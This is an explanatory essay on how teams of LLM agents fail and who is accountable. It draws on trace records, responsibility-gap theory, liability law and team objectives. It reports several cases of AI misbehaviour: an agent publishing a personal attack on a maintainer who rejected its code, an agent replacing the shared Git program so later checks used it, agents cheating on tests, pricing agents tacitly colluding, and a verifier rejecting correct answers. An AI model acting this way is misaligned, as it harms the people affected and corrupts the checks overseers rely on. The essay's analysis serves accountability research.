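Zhang et al., Chen et al., and Liao et al. all assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. But coding agents that claim their own tasks often work in parallel and may overwrite one another's files.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run in which one agent set up test data for Markdown and another agent replaced it with test data for JSON. The first agent carried on without knowing it had the wrong data. In another run, an agent replaced the shared copy of Git, the version-control program, so later checks used the altered program.

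When agents work in parallel, it is difficult to say which mistake came first. In a study by Mieczkowski and colleagues, two agents planned to round numbers to different lengths in the same function. Either choice might have been fine alone, and changing either to match the other would have removed the conflict. The earliest-correction rule would select whichever choice appeared first in the trace, even if the agents chose simultaneously.

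An agent may also edit a file that has changed since the agent read it. If the edit suits the old version but not the new one, the agent's decision was correct given what it had read. A trace that shows only the project's state at the time would make the edit look like a careless mistake.

Reruns become less reliable too. If the JSON agent runs a few seconds later the second time, the Markdown agent may finish before its data is replaced, and the run then succeeds without any correction. An investigator therefore has to reproduce the original order of reads and writes, or compare many reruns with the correction against many without it.

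An investigator can avoid inventing an order by placing one step before another only if the first step's effects could have reached the agent taking the second. Several mistakes may then be tied for earliest. The investigator can treat them as joint causes and apply a graded measure.

### What a trace has to record

A self-organizing team has no orchestrator's plan for an investigator to consult, so the trace has to show how the agents divided the work.

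| What to record | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Claims, including when agents made and released them | Which agent held a task when it went wrong |
| Refusals, and the open tasks an agent saw but left | Which agents could have taken a neglected task |
| Everything an agent had seen when it acted | Whether the agent made a mistake or acted sensibly on bad information |
| The version of each file an agent read and wrote | Whether agents worked from different versions or overwrote one another |
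| What one agent handed over and what the next received | Whether an error began before or after the handover |

Refusals are the easiest of these to miss. An agent may pass over a task without mentioning it, which leaves no sign of the decision in a record of messages and tool calls. The team's software therefore has to save the task list each agent saw when it chose. It should also save each agent's permissions, because an agent that could not have done the task did not cause the failure by leaving it.

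The TraceElephant results give some idea of how much the other records help. When Chen and colleagues withheld only the agents' inputs, the investigator's step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, proposes also recording what agents store in and retrieve from memory, and linking each claim to its evidence.

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a shared log of how coding agents claim and divide work. Software could automatically detect conflicting edits, repeated discoveries and cases where agents kept waiting for a lock from the log. Several of these problems did not appear in the history of pull requests, the proposed code changes that developers normally review. The log also helped prevent duplicate work, as the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%.

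Tracing a failure also depends on how the team stores its log. In Sarkar's tests, every agent's copy of the shared log ended up identical and complete, whereas a tracker kept in an ordinary file lost some entries when agents wrote at the same time. A team that uses such a file may lose evidence of the conflicts an investigator needs to understand.

To rerun the team, an investigator also needs the trace to include the model version, its settings and its original outputs. A model's outputs can vary even with deliberate randomness turned off. By reusing the original outputs, the investigator can replay the run exactly up to the suspect step and have the model generate new outputs only from there.

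Sometimes the only surviving record is a finished document. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes building traceability into the text as agents generate it, so that an investigator can recover which agent wrote which part. This could help trace a false statement in a joint report, but it can't show which agent passed over a missing section.

Complete traces can be risky to keep. Chen and colleagues warn that agents' inputs and tool calls may contain private information or trade secrets, and they suggest replacing sensitive content with redacted versions or hashes, which are short codes computed from the content. An investigator can use hashes to check whether two agents read the same version of a file. But hashes don't reveal what the file said, so the investigator would need the original to tell whether an agent misread it.

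## Who is accountable for what a self-organizing team does?

Tracing a failure to an agent does not settle who is accountable for it, because an agent can't pay damages or lose its job. The people around the agent may each have a good excuse. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty in government the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result.

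The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in 2004. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), he argued that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, so no human can bear responsibility for it. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

A self-organizing team can have both problems at once. Suppose again that three agents build a login feature and none takes the task of limiting password attempts. One person asked for the feature, another wrote the agents' instructions, and a company trained the model. None of these people decided to leave out the limit or knew which agent would do what.

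### Gaps and diffusion

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives exact definitions of both terms for a simple case in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier agents did. After a bad outcome, an agent is responsible if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the later agents did. The protocol has a responsibility gap if a bad outcome can occur for which no agent is responsible, and diffusion of responsibility if one can occur for which two or more agents are responsible.

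Two factories on a river illustrate diffusion of responsibility. The fish die only if both factories pollute, so either factory could have saved them by not polluting, and each can blame the other. The three agents that passed over the password task are in the same position if taking the task would have been enough to get it done.

Jiang and Naumov illustrate a gap with clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor agree. Suppose both refuse, and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent. Neither could have guaranteed clemency, because the other could still have refused. By this definition, nobody is responsible for the execution, whichever of them decides first.

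In other cases, the order of decisions matters. Suppose a woman and two men enter a dance competition, and at least one of the men has to wear the same colour as the woman. If all three choose at once and nobody matches, there is a responsibility gap, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If the woman chooses first, either man could match her, so both are responsible for a mismatch. If she chooses last, she can match either man, so she alone is responsible. Similarly, a developer could let one coding agent choose a file format last, so that one agent could always have prevented a mismatch.

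Giving one agent this much control may be unavoidable in some protocols. Jiang and Naumov cite a proof by Naumov and Tao about protocols in which agents act simultaneously over several steps and can see everything that has happened so far. Such a protocol is free of gaps only if every possible run includes a step at which one agent can secure either outcome. The team can still divide the work among its agents.

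Checking a protocol for gaps is hard in general, because the checker has to confirm that for every run that ends badly, some agent had an action that would have worked against every later response. This "every, some, every" pattern makes the problem Π₃-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems that arise in scheduling. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, one level lower. Checking that a protocol has neither gaps nor diffusion is also only Π₂-complete, which Jiang and Naumov did not expect.

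These results apply to protocols written as compact formulas. A computer can quickly check a full list of possible runs, but the list grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with four choices each have 1,024 possible runs, and twenty have about a trillion. For LLM agents, the larger obstacle is that nobody can list the choices.

The definition is also too strict for agents that make mistakes. If each agent had only a 95% chance of adding the password limit correctly when it tried, none could have guaranteed success, so the diffusion of responsibility among the three agents would become a responsibility gap. Under Porter and colleagues' test, an actor is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. This test gives the opposite result in the clemency case. Either refusal was enough to deny clemency, so both the board and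 the governor are causes of the execution.

Jiang and Naumov add that, for now, the responsibility of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers, which can remove a responsibility gap. If one company owns both agents that refused to approve a security fix, it could have had both approve it, so it alone is responsible under the formal definition. But this treats the company as if it chose every action its agents take, and Matthias worried that nobody has that kind of control over a learning machine.

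### The accountability incompleteness theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove that full accountability becomes impossible once agents are autonomous enough. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares among the people and AI agents involved, and require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability.** Only someone whose action affected the probability of the outcome can have a share.
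- **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share can exceed the probability they could have given the outcome beforehand, knowing their own action and what they had observed.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one share must reach a minimum size.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. In a loop with three members, for example, a developer instructs a coding agent, a testing agent checks the coding agent's work, and the developer revises the instructions after reading the test report.

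An AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers. One is the probability that it acts in a way its human supervisor would not approve. The other is the proportion of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor does not share. An agent that scores 0.9 and 0.89 has an autonomy of about 0.8.

Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. These are outcomes that only the loop's members can affect, so nobody else can take a share. In a loop of n members, the shares therefore add up to at most

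n × (1 − Λ)

The members' shares of responsibility can add up to 1 only if the autonomy Λ is at most 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members. For three members, this limit is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.8, each share is at most 0.2, so the three add up to at most 0.6, leaving at least 0.4 of the responsibility unassigned.

Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate autonomy for several imagined organizations. A clinic where two AI systems and a physician form a loop has an autonomy of 0.175, far below the threshold, while a trading firm reaches 0.621, just below it. They also generated 3,000 artificial organizations, and all of them matched the theorem. This was almost guaranteed, because the program calculated the unassigned responsibility with the theorem's own formula. They accept that these experiments test only the model's internal consistency. Nobody has yet measured Λ for a real team.

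The formula also implies that accountability gets easier as a loop gains members, which is the reverse of the problem that Thompson described. At an autonomy of 0.8, a loop of three leaves 40% of the responsibility unassigned, but a loop of five can assign all of it.

### Where the proof fails

The proof depends on the claim that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga reach it by limiting how much information each member has about the outcome, which is not the same as limiting the probability that a member can foresee it.

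Suppose 95 out of 100 jobs like this one finish late. A developer who doesn't know what her agents are doing can still predict with 95% confidence that the next job will be late. Even though she might learn nothing more by watching them, she already foresees the outcome well. Yet if the agents' autonomy is 0.8, the theorem would limit her foresight to 0.2.

The appendix contains the missing term. It gives the bound

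foresight ≤ P(outcome) + √(information / 2)

where P(outcome) is how probable the outcome was to begin with. Even if the information is zero, foresight can be as high as P(outcome). Tibebu and Shemtaga then combine this bound with their model of autonomy and arrive at 1 − Λ, without explaining what happened to P(outcome).

Their longer proof shows that there is a limit to how well one member can predict another's actions. This doesn't fix the argument, because different actions can lead to the same outcome. The developer may not be able to guess which agent will edit the login page but still be quite sure that one of them will.

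The claim cannot be right in general. Suppose a job either succeeds or fails, and only the loop's members can affect which. At an autonomy of 0.8, the theorem limits each member's probabilities of success and failure to 0.2 each, so they add up to at most 0.4. But one of the two must happen, so they have to add up to 1.

The argument still partly holds for rare outcomes. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and the members know nothing more, each can foresee it with a probability of only 1%. Under the axioms, three members could together bear at most 3% of the responsibility.

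However, this result doesn't depend on AI, autonomy or feedback loops. Suppose a driver knowingly takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of crashing and then crashes, with no one else contributing. The foreseeability axiom limits the driver's share of responsibility to 0.0001, so nearly all the responsibility falls on no one. Yet Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that accountability is always possible where there is no loop. To show this, they assume that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which they justify with a legal test for causation that has nothing to do with foresight.

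The axioms conflict whenever a harmful outcome is unlikely enough, which suggests that at least one of them is wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a level of autonomy at which accountability breaks down.

### Should foresight limit responsibility?

The foreseeability axiom is the least convincing of the four. Tibebu and Shemtaga base it partly on the principle that people can be responsible only for what they could have avoided. This is a good reason to require some foresight, but it doesn't follow that responsibility should be proportional to the risk. A driver who texts at the wheel, knowing that this carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of hitting someone, bears more than a thousandth of the blame if they hit someone.

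They also cite proportional causation, a proposal in the law of civil wrongs under which liability rises with the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But this probability is separate from how well the defendant could have predicted the harm. For example, a factory may almost certainly have caused an explosion that had seemed very unlikely the day before.

Some legal rules require even less foresight. Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for certain kinds of harm even if it wasn't at fault. Under joint and several liability, courts can hold each defendant liable for the whole harm when they can't divide it among the defendants. Suppose agents from three companies together destroy a customer's records, causing a $90,000 loss. The customer can claim the full amount from any of the companies, but no more than $90,000 in total. The company that pays can usually seek contributions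 from the others.

Under joint liability, the customer can therefore be compensated without knowing which agent did what, and the companies can argue about their shares of the cost afterwards. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this rule as a precedent for sharing accountability when no individual can bear it. They also use it to defend the completeness axiom, although the rule allows a court to hold one defendant liable for far more than that defendant could have foreseen.

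They offer other ways to avoid their result. One is to leave some responsibility unassigned. In the loop of three with an autonomy of 0.8, at most 60% could be assigned. Another is to give shares to groups as well as individuals. They say the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. By their own account, then, the theorem rules out only schemes that divide all the responsibility among individuals.

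### The case that the gap is real

The failure of one proof doesn't mean somebody is always accountable. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements of people, organizations and AI systems make accountability unachievable. In these arrangements, nobody is available who can explain what happened, accept judgement and face consequences.

Researchers drew up a list of 20 conditions that contribute to this problem, based on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Several are likely to affect self-organizing teams. Responsibility can spread across departments and suppliers, agents can create more agents faster than anyone can track, and the person formally in charge may have no power to intervene.

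The main case involves an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. It proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It had its own blog and accounts that seemed to belong to a human programmer, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. OpenClaw's developers, a model provider and add-on developers had all supplied parts of the system, and OpenClaw's licence disclaimed liability.

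Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case. The count is hard to interpret because they did not apply the list to a system whose operators are clearly accountable. An ordinary company with several suppliers might also meet many of the conditions. The case involved only one agent, though a team whose members had hidden operators would be even harder to deal with.

The OpenClaw incident is good evidence that victims can have nobody to turn to, but weaker evidence that this is unavoidable, since a rule requiring operators to register their agents would have given the maintainer someone to contact. Nguyen and colleagues call accountability "unachievable" in the sense that no effort can succeed while the arrangement stays as it is, and they accept that changing the arrangement may make accountability possible. One of their interviewees, a computer science professor, compared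 harm from an AI system to a dog bite, for which the victim sues the owner.

### Can existing institutions cope?

In 2022, the philosopher Peter Königs questioned whether responsibility gaps are a problem. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, people who take this view expect existing institutions to absorb any remaining uncertainty.

Courts and insurers already deal with harms that have many causes and no obvious culprit. When a factory's machinery injures someone, the victim can often get compensation without finding out which engineer made the mistake. Strict and joint liability could work the same way when a team of agents harms someone, if the victim can find a company with enough money to pay.

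The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 extends this approach to software. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective software without proof of fault, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. National laws under the directive are due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive protects individuals, so if a team of agents deleted a business's database, the business would have to rely on contracts or other law. The directive also has no special rule for teams of agents, so a court would have to decide whether a protocol that let agents skip a security task was a defect.

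Compensation is only one purpose of accountability. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps, concerning culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. An insurance payment doesn't show that anyone was culpable, and it may not produce an explanation. John Danaher has described a "retribution gap", in which people want to see someone punished but nobody deserves it. Existing institutions can probably deal with many of the financial losses that teams of agents cause. They are much less likely to satisfy a demand for blame, and in some cases nobody may deserve it.

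Agents also differ from the employees these institutions developed around. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw can affect every copy of an agent at once. An insurer can normally expect employees' mistakes to be fairly independent, but if a thousand customers run the same team of agents, one bad instruction could produce a thousand claims on the same day.

### Treating the team like a company

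Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest company law as a model. When a company causes harm, the law can hold the company itself liable instead of looking for an individual employee to blame. They think similar legal and technical structures could make a collective of agents liable as a single body.

This approach fits self-organizing teams well in one respect. A team may fail because of how its agents' actions combined, even if no single agent made a serious mistake. The victim could then claim against the team and leave its members to settle their individual shares.

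A team of agents can be harder to hold accountable than a company, which has an address, directors and usually some money. The team may exist for forty minutes and own nothing. Tomašev and colleagues propose measures that could help in a future market where large numbers of agents trade with one another. Every agent, including any created by other agents, would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Agents taking on high-risk tasks would deposit money, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Insurers would set premiums according to risk and refuse to cover agents without adequate controls.

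The deposit would have to be large enough to cover the damage. If a team has deposited $1,000 and destroys records worth $90,000, the customer is still $89,000 short. Treating the team as a separate legal body could make the customer worse off if the owners of its agents could use it to shield their own money from the customer's claim. Shareholders normally have this protection, so a law that copied company structures would have to decide whether the owners of agents should have it too.

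Once every agent has a known legal owner, a separate legal body adds little for a team that belongs to one company, because the victim can claim against that company. Collective liability would be more useful when the agents belong to many owners and nobody can tell whose agent did the damage.

### Holding the deployer to account

For a team within one organization, the most practical answer is to hold the deployer accountable for how it set up the team. The deployer doesn't assign individual tasks, but it chooses the coordination protocol, even if somebody else wrote it. It also decides what the agents can see, how they claim tasks, what they are allowed to do, and who checks the result.

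A deployer can test how these choices affect behaviour. Mao and colleagues' coding agents worked faster than a single agent when they could see who had claimed each task, and slower than a single agent when they couldn't. Vaid's agents cheated far more often when their instructions contained one extra sentence about passing the tests. A deployer can foresee that a protocol with certain weaknesses will sometimes cause certain kinds of failure, even if it can't foresee every action its agents will take.

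In the login example, the developer could have known that agents sometimes leave tasks undone, even though she couldn't have predicted that A, B and C would all pass over the password task. She could have added a rule that sends any unclaimed task to a particular agent or alerts a person. She is accountable for leaving out that rule, no matter which agent's choice an investigator later identifies as the decisive error.

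One possible control Reid and colleagues list is assigning accountability in advance to a role, such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions. This matters most for what they call diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm. Better records can't identify a decisive step in these cases because no single action caused the harm.

The accountable person also needs enough time and authority to do the job. If 16 agents each ask for approval 30 times an hour, a single reviewer has 7.5 seconds per request and will probably approve nearly everything. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and sending only the riskier actions to people. An organization can also insert known errors into the queue to see how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer can't stop the agents or reverse their actions, naming that person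 as accountable mainly gives the organization someone to blame.

Even a reviewer with full authority can't explain a failure without adequate records. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, assessed how well four kinds of automated system could supply six kinds of evidence about a decision. Systems with fixed rules could fully supply five, while systems of AI agents could fully supply none. This was one researcher's analysis of system designs, not a test of real organizations, but it suggests that a company could follow all its formal procedures and still be unable to explain what its agents did.

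The deployer isn't always the only party at fault. A small business may buy a finished team of agents from a supplier and be unable to change the protocol or realistically test it. The business can still answer for its decision to use the product and for the permissions it gave the agents. The supplier should answer for the protocol, and the model's developer for defects in the model. Contracts can divide the costs among the three, but a customer who is harmed shouldn't have to wait for them to agree.

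### When the agents belong to different organizations

Reid and colleagues' framework, published in August 2026, describes how these arrangements weaken as agents start to work across organizational boundaries. It has three levels. Under singular governance, one organization controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organizations follow shared rules, as in an online marketplace. In open environments, agents meet on the internet with no common authority. The framework sets out risks and possible controls, but it isn't law, and organizations decide which controls to use.

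When one organization governs all the agents, it can solve much of the accountability problem by giving each agent its own identity and a named owner. It also needs to record whom an agent was working for on each task, since one agent may serve several people.

Under federated governance, each organization sees only its own part of what happened. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have a dispute, each company has a log of its own agent's actions, and the two logs may not match. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared system of identities and a shared log that nobody can secretly alter. Each organization would also sign its own agents' records, which stops it from later disowning them but doesn't prove that they are true.

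In one of their examples, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant to set the limit at $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. An investigator can easily trace this mistake to the buyer's systems. But the seller relied on the agreement and may already have shipped the goods, so the buyer can't simply cancel and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could have reduced the risk by requiring agents to confirm their authority immediately before a purchase, or by allowing a cooling-off period.

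In another example, harm arises without any such mistake. Several shops tell their pricing agents to maximize profit. Each agent learns that its rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises, so prices settle well above the competitive level. The agents never exchange a message, and no shop told its agent to collude. Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace monitor prices across all the sellers and suspend the agents involved. Only the marketplace can see the whole pattern, so it makes sense to hold it accountable for monitoring. Each shop could still be accountable for continuing to use its agent once it knew what was happening.

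Open environments are the hardest case, because there may be no marketplace to monitor the agents and no owner to contact. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. A rule that makes owners liable doesn't help a victim who can't identify the agent's owner.

Technical standards for checking agents' identities already exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Companies can issue them for their own agents but have little reason to do so for anyone else's. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to issue them, but report that none has taken this on. Until one does, an organization can make its own agents identifiable in open environments, but it can't make other organizations do the same.

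## How can a goal be specified for the team as a whole?

It is hard to hold a deployer accountable for a bad result unless someone has defined a good result. In robotics, the team objective is usually a formula, and changing it can change which robot does which task, even if the robots and tasks stay the same.

### Two robots and three targets

Suppose two robots stand on a straight line, one at 0 and the other at 31, and have to visit targets at 5, 10 and 20. If the goal is to minimize the total distance, the robot at 0 should visit all three, which takes 20 units. Sharing the targets would take 21, because the first robot would travel 10 to reach the targets at 5 and 10, and the second would travel 11 to reach the one at 20. But if the goal is to minimize the longest trip, the robots should share the targets this way, because the longest trip is then 11 instead of 20.

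*Optimized Algorithms for Multi-Agent Routing* (Kishimoto and Sturtevant, 2008) calls these objectives MiniSum and MiniMax. MiniSum suits a team that is short of fuel, and MiniMax suits a team that is short of time.

A developer with several coding agents faces the same choice. If one agent has already read the module that contains the bugs, it can fix them all with the fewest tokens. Dividing the bugs among several agents may be faster, but the other agents then have to read the module too. The agents can't tell from the instruction "fix these bugs" whether the developer would rather save tokens or time.

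### From an objective to a bid

*Generation of Bidding Rules for Auction-Based Robot Coordination* (Tovey, Lagoudakis and colleagues, 2005) proposed the first systematic way to derive bidding rules from a team objective. In the auctions it considers, the robots bid for one target per round and the lowest bid wins. Each bid should reflect the team's cost if that robot won the target.

For MiniSum, a robot bids the extra distance it would have to travel:

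bid = shortest route with the new target − shortest route without it

*The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006) shows why robots can keep the team's total travel distance low by bidding individually on targets. Each robot bids the distance a target would add to its own route. Only the winner's route changes, so the team's total distance rises by exactly the winning bid. The robots don't need to know which targets the others already have.

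For MiniMax, a robot bids the full length of its new route. After each round, the longest route is either the previous longest or the winner's new route, so choosing the lowest bid keeps the longest route as short as possible for that round.

On the line, both rules give the targets at 5 and 10 to the robot at 0. They differ only in the last round, when the target at 20 is left:

| Objective | Bid from the robot at 0 | Bid from the robot at 31 | Winner |
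|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSum | 20 − 10 = 10 | 11 | Robot at 0 |
| MiniMax | 20 | 11 | Robot at 31 |

*Tutorial on Auction-Based Agent Coordination at AAAI 2006* (Dias, Jones and colleagues, 2006) compares such rules in simulations with two robots and ten scattered targets. It includes a third objective, MiniAve, which minimizes the average time at which the robots reach the targets and suits search and rescue.

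| Bidding rule | Total distance | Longest route | Average arrival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For MiniSum | 193.5 | 168.5 | 79.2 |
| For MiniMax | 219.2 | 125.8 | 61.4 |
| For MiniAve | 219.2 | 128.5 | 59.1 |
| Best possible | 189.2 | 109.3 | 55.5 |

Each rule did best on its own objective. The MiniSum rule came within 3% of the shortest possible total distance, but its longest route was 54% longer than necessary.

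The choice of objective also affects how close to the minimum a result is guaranteed to be. Koenig and colleagues' rule never produces more than twice the minimum total distance, provided that the robots know the terrain, the distance between two places is the same for every robot and in both directions, and no detour is shorter than the direct route. For MiniMax, Kishimoto and Sturtevant's guarantee for a similar rule weakens as the team grows. With n robots, the longest trip is at most 2n times the minimum, or ten times for a team of five.

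These rules can miss the best allocation because they consider only one target at a time. *Improving Sequential Single-Item Auctions* (Zheng, Koenig and Tovey, 2006) studies auctions that look further ahead. *Auction-Consensus Algorithm with Learned Bidding Scheme for Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Tarawneh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written scoring rule in the consensus-based bundle algorithm with a learned one. A designer who uses either method still has to decide what the team should optimize.

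### When agents follow their own rewards

Agents may choose whatever gives them the most reward instead of bidding by a rule that serves the team. This can happen if they belong to different owners, or if a developer has trained each one on its own reward. Whether the team does well then depends on how the agents' rewards relate to the team objective.

Suppose two agents can each work on one of two tasks, worth 10 and 4 to the team, and duplicated work adds nothing. Agents on the same task share its value equally. If both work on the first task, each gets 5. An agent that moved to the second would get 4, so both stay. The team gets 10, when it could have had 14 with one agent on each task.

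In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer suggest rewarding each agent for the difference it makes:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here G is the value of the team's work, z is what all the agents do, and z₋ᵢ is z with agent i's actions removed. Wolpert and Tumer call this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Many later writers call it the difference reward.

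When both agents do the first task, each gets a difference reward of 10 − 10 = 0, because the other would have done the task anyway. If one moves to the second task, it gets 14 − 10 = 4, and the one that stays gets 14 − 4 = 10. Neither can then gain by switching tasks, and the team gets 14.

Because G(z₋ᵢ) doesn't depend on what agent i does, agent i's reward and the team's value change by the same amount when only agent i changes its action. Wolpert and Tumer call a system "factored" when an agent can't raise its own reward by lowering the team's value. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), they conclude that a factored system can't have a tragedy of the commons, in the sense that no agent has a reason to leave the best overall arrangement.

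Giving every agent a reward equal to the full value of the team's work would also make the system factored. But in a team of 100, an agent could do its task well and still get a lower reward because three others failed. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio. Difference rewards improve the ratio by removing much of the other agents' effect on each agent's reward.

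Difference rewards have two practical problems. Someone has to work out what the team would have achieved without each agent, which is easy with two tasks but may require many reruns with a real team. The agents also have to avoid switching tasks at the same time, because if both leave the first task together, both end up on the second and the team gets only 4.

### How much selfish choices can cost

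In 2002, Adrian Vetta proved a limit on the loss from selfish choices. Once no agent can gain by changing its action alone, the team has at least half of the best possible value, if three conditions hold:

- Extra work never lowers the team's value, and it adds no more when others are already doing more.
- Each agent's reward is at least its marginal contribution, meaning the difference it makes to the team's value.
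- The rewards add up to no more than the team's value.

Equal sharing meets these conditions in the two-task example, where the team got 10 out of a possible 14. It can do much worse in a larger team. Suppose ten agents can choose among one task worth 10 and nine worth 0.99 each. If all ten work on the first task, each gets 1, so none will move for 0.99. The team gets 10 when it could have had almost 19.

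Difference rewards would spread these ten agents across the ten tasks, but they don't always produce the best assignment. Agent A from the earlier auction example is worth 10 on task 1 and 9 on task 2, while agent B is worth 9 and 1. Suppose only the better result counts when both do the same task. If A starts on task 1 and B on task 2, the team gets 11. Neither agent can raise the total by moving alone, but swapping tasks would raise it to 18.

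Vetta's limit doesn't apply when tasks are worth more together than separately. For example, suppose a login feature is worth 10, but only if one agent writes the database part and another writes the interface. Each agent could instead fix a small bug worth 1. If both are fixing bugs, an agent that switches alone to the login feature contributes nothing, so neither switches, and the team gets 2 instead of 10.

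A developer also can't assume that LLM agents will respond to rewards as the theory requires. Training agents with rewards shapes the model, but telling each agent in a prompt that it will earn its marginal contribution only adds another instruction, which the agent might not follow.

### High reward without cooperation

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (August 2026), Mao and Perrault tested what agents learn when they all receive the same team reward. They trained small language models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, to play cooperative games. The agents chose from menus of feasible actions, such as picking up an onion, and ordinary software carried out the movements.

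In one game, two cooks made onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen, each with everything needed to make it. After training, a pair built on Qwen3-4B delivered an average of 6.8 soups per episode, up from 0.2, but the cooks never passed each other anything. One cook chose to load onions in about 69% of its decisions and also did the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time.

Mao and Perrault then ran each cook alone. One delivered four soups and the other two, so both had learned the whole job. Mao and Perrault call the pair a worker and an idler, but the pair delivered nearly three more soups than the better cook did alone, so the idler may have helped more than that label suggests. However, the better cook had trained with a partner and may have done worse alone for that reason.

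In a second kitchen, one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots and serving window. The trained pair delivered 7.57 soups on average, while either cook alone delivered none. Here the team's reward was good evidence of cooperation, because the cooks couldn't earn it without cooperating.

The training method gave every agent the same credit for a run, so a good run reinforced the decision to wait as well as the decision to load onions. A difference reward would have distinguished between these decisions. But a developer who wanted only soup got what she asked for. If she also cared about the cost of running a second agent, she left that out of the objective.

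The reward can also understate what a team has learned. In another game, seven agents ate apples from six patches, and a patch died once they had eaten its last apple. Training raised the average number eaten from about 77 to 98. The untrained agents had destroyed all six patches by about step 200, whereas the trained agents still had about 2.5 when the game ended at step 400. The score counted only apples eaten, so it did not include the value of the surviving patches, which would matter a great deal to someone who wanted apples later.

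The contrast between reward and cooperation appeared across four models and five training runs, but Mao and Perrault checked which agent took which role in only one run. They also didn't test larger models or tasks such as programming. A developer could still use their solo test. If a team does equally well without one of its agents, that agent is either unnecessary or easily replaced by its teammates.

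### A goal in words

Koenig and colleagues didn't have to worry about robots pursuing the wrong goal, because the designers controlled both the auction and the robots' preferences. A developer who writes a goal in words has much less control, since each agent has to interpret the wording.

Suppose a user asks a team of agents for "a secure login feature". One agent may take "secure" to mean encrypting the connection, another storing passwords safely, and a third limiting password attempts. If each assumes that its own part makes the feature secure, all three can finish their work and still leave a weakness that none of them addressed.

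Anything she cares about but leaves out becomes an externality, like the blocked corridor in the mapping example. Gerkey and Matarić considered it vital to include every relevant aspect of the robots and their environment. This may be possible for a mapping job, but for software nobody is likely to write down the whole list, which could include privacy, running costs, and how easily another programmer can change the code next year.

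A goal written in words is less precise than a formula but may cover more, as long as the agents fill the gaps as the developer would have. For example, a language model asked to build a login page may limit password attempts without being told to, because many login pages in its training data do. An agent that maximizes a formula has no reason to add such a limit unless the limit raises the formula's value.

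### How goals change during the work

Even if all the agents start with the right interpretation of the goal, they may not keep it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal. In one example, a verifier repeatedly rejects answers that already meet the team's goal. Each rejection looks reasonable for an agent whose role is to check answers, but together the rejections can turn a successful run into a failure.

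Shen and colleagues trained a separate steering agent to watch for drift. It first quickly estimates how much an intervention could change the outcome. If the estimate is high enough, it reasons at more length and intervenes. To train it, they returned to points in earlier runs, tried several interventions at each, and compared the final results with the result without intervention.

In a team with five roles, the trained steering agent raised scores on search tasks by 5.34 percentage points. An untrained one lowered them, so adding a steering agent can make drift worse. The training relied on questions with known answers. A developer who can't say exactly what a good login feature is would have no such answers to train on.

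Delegation gives a goal more chances to change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model in which each handover loses a share ε of the original intent. After k handovers, the share lost is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

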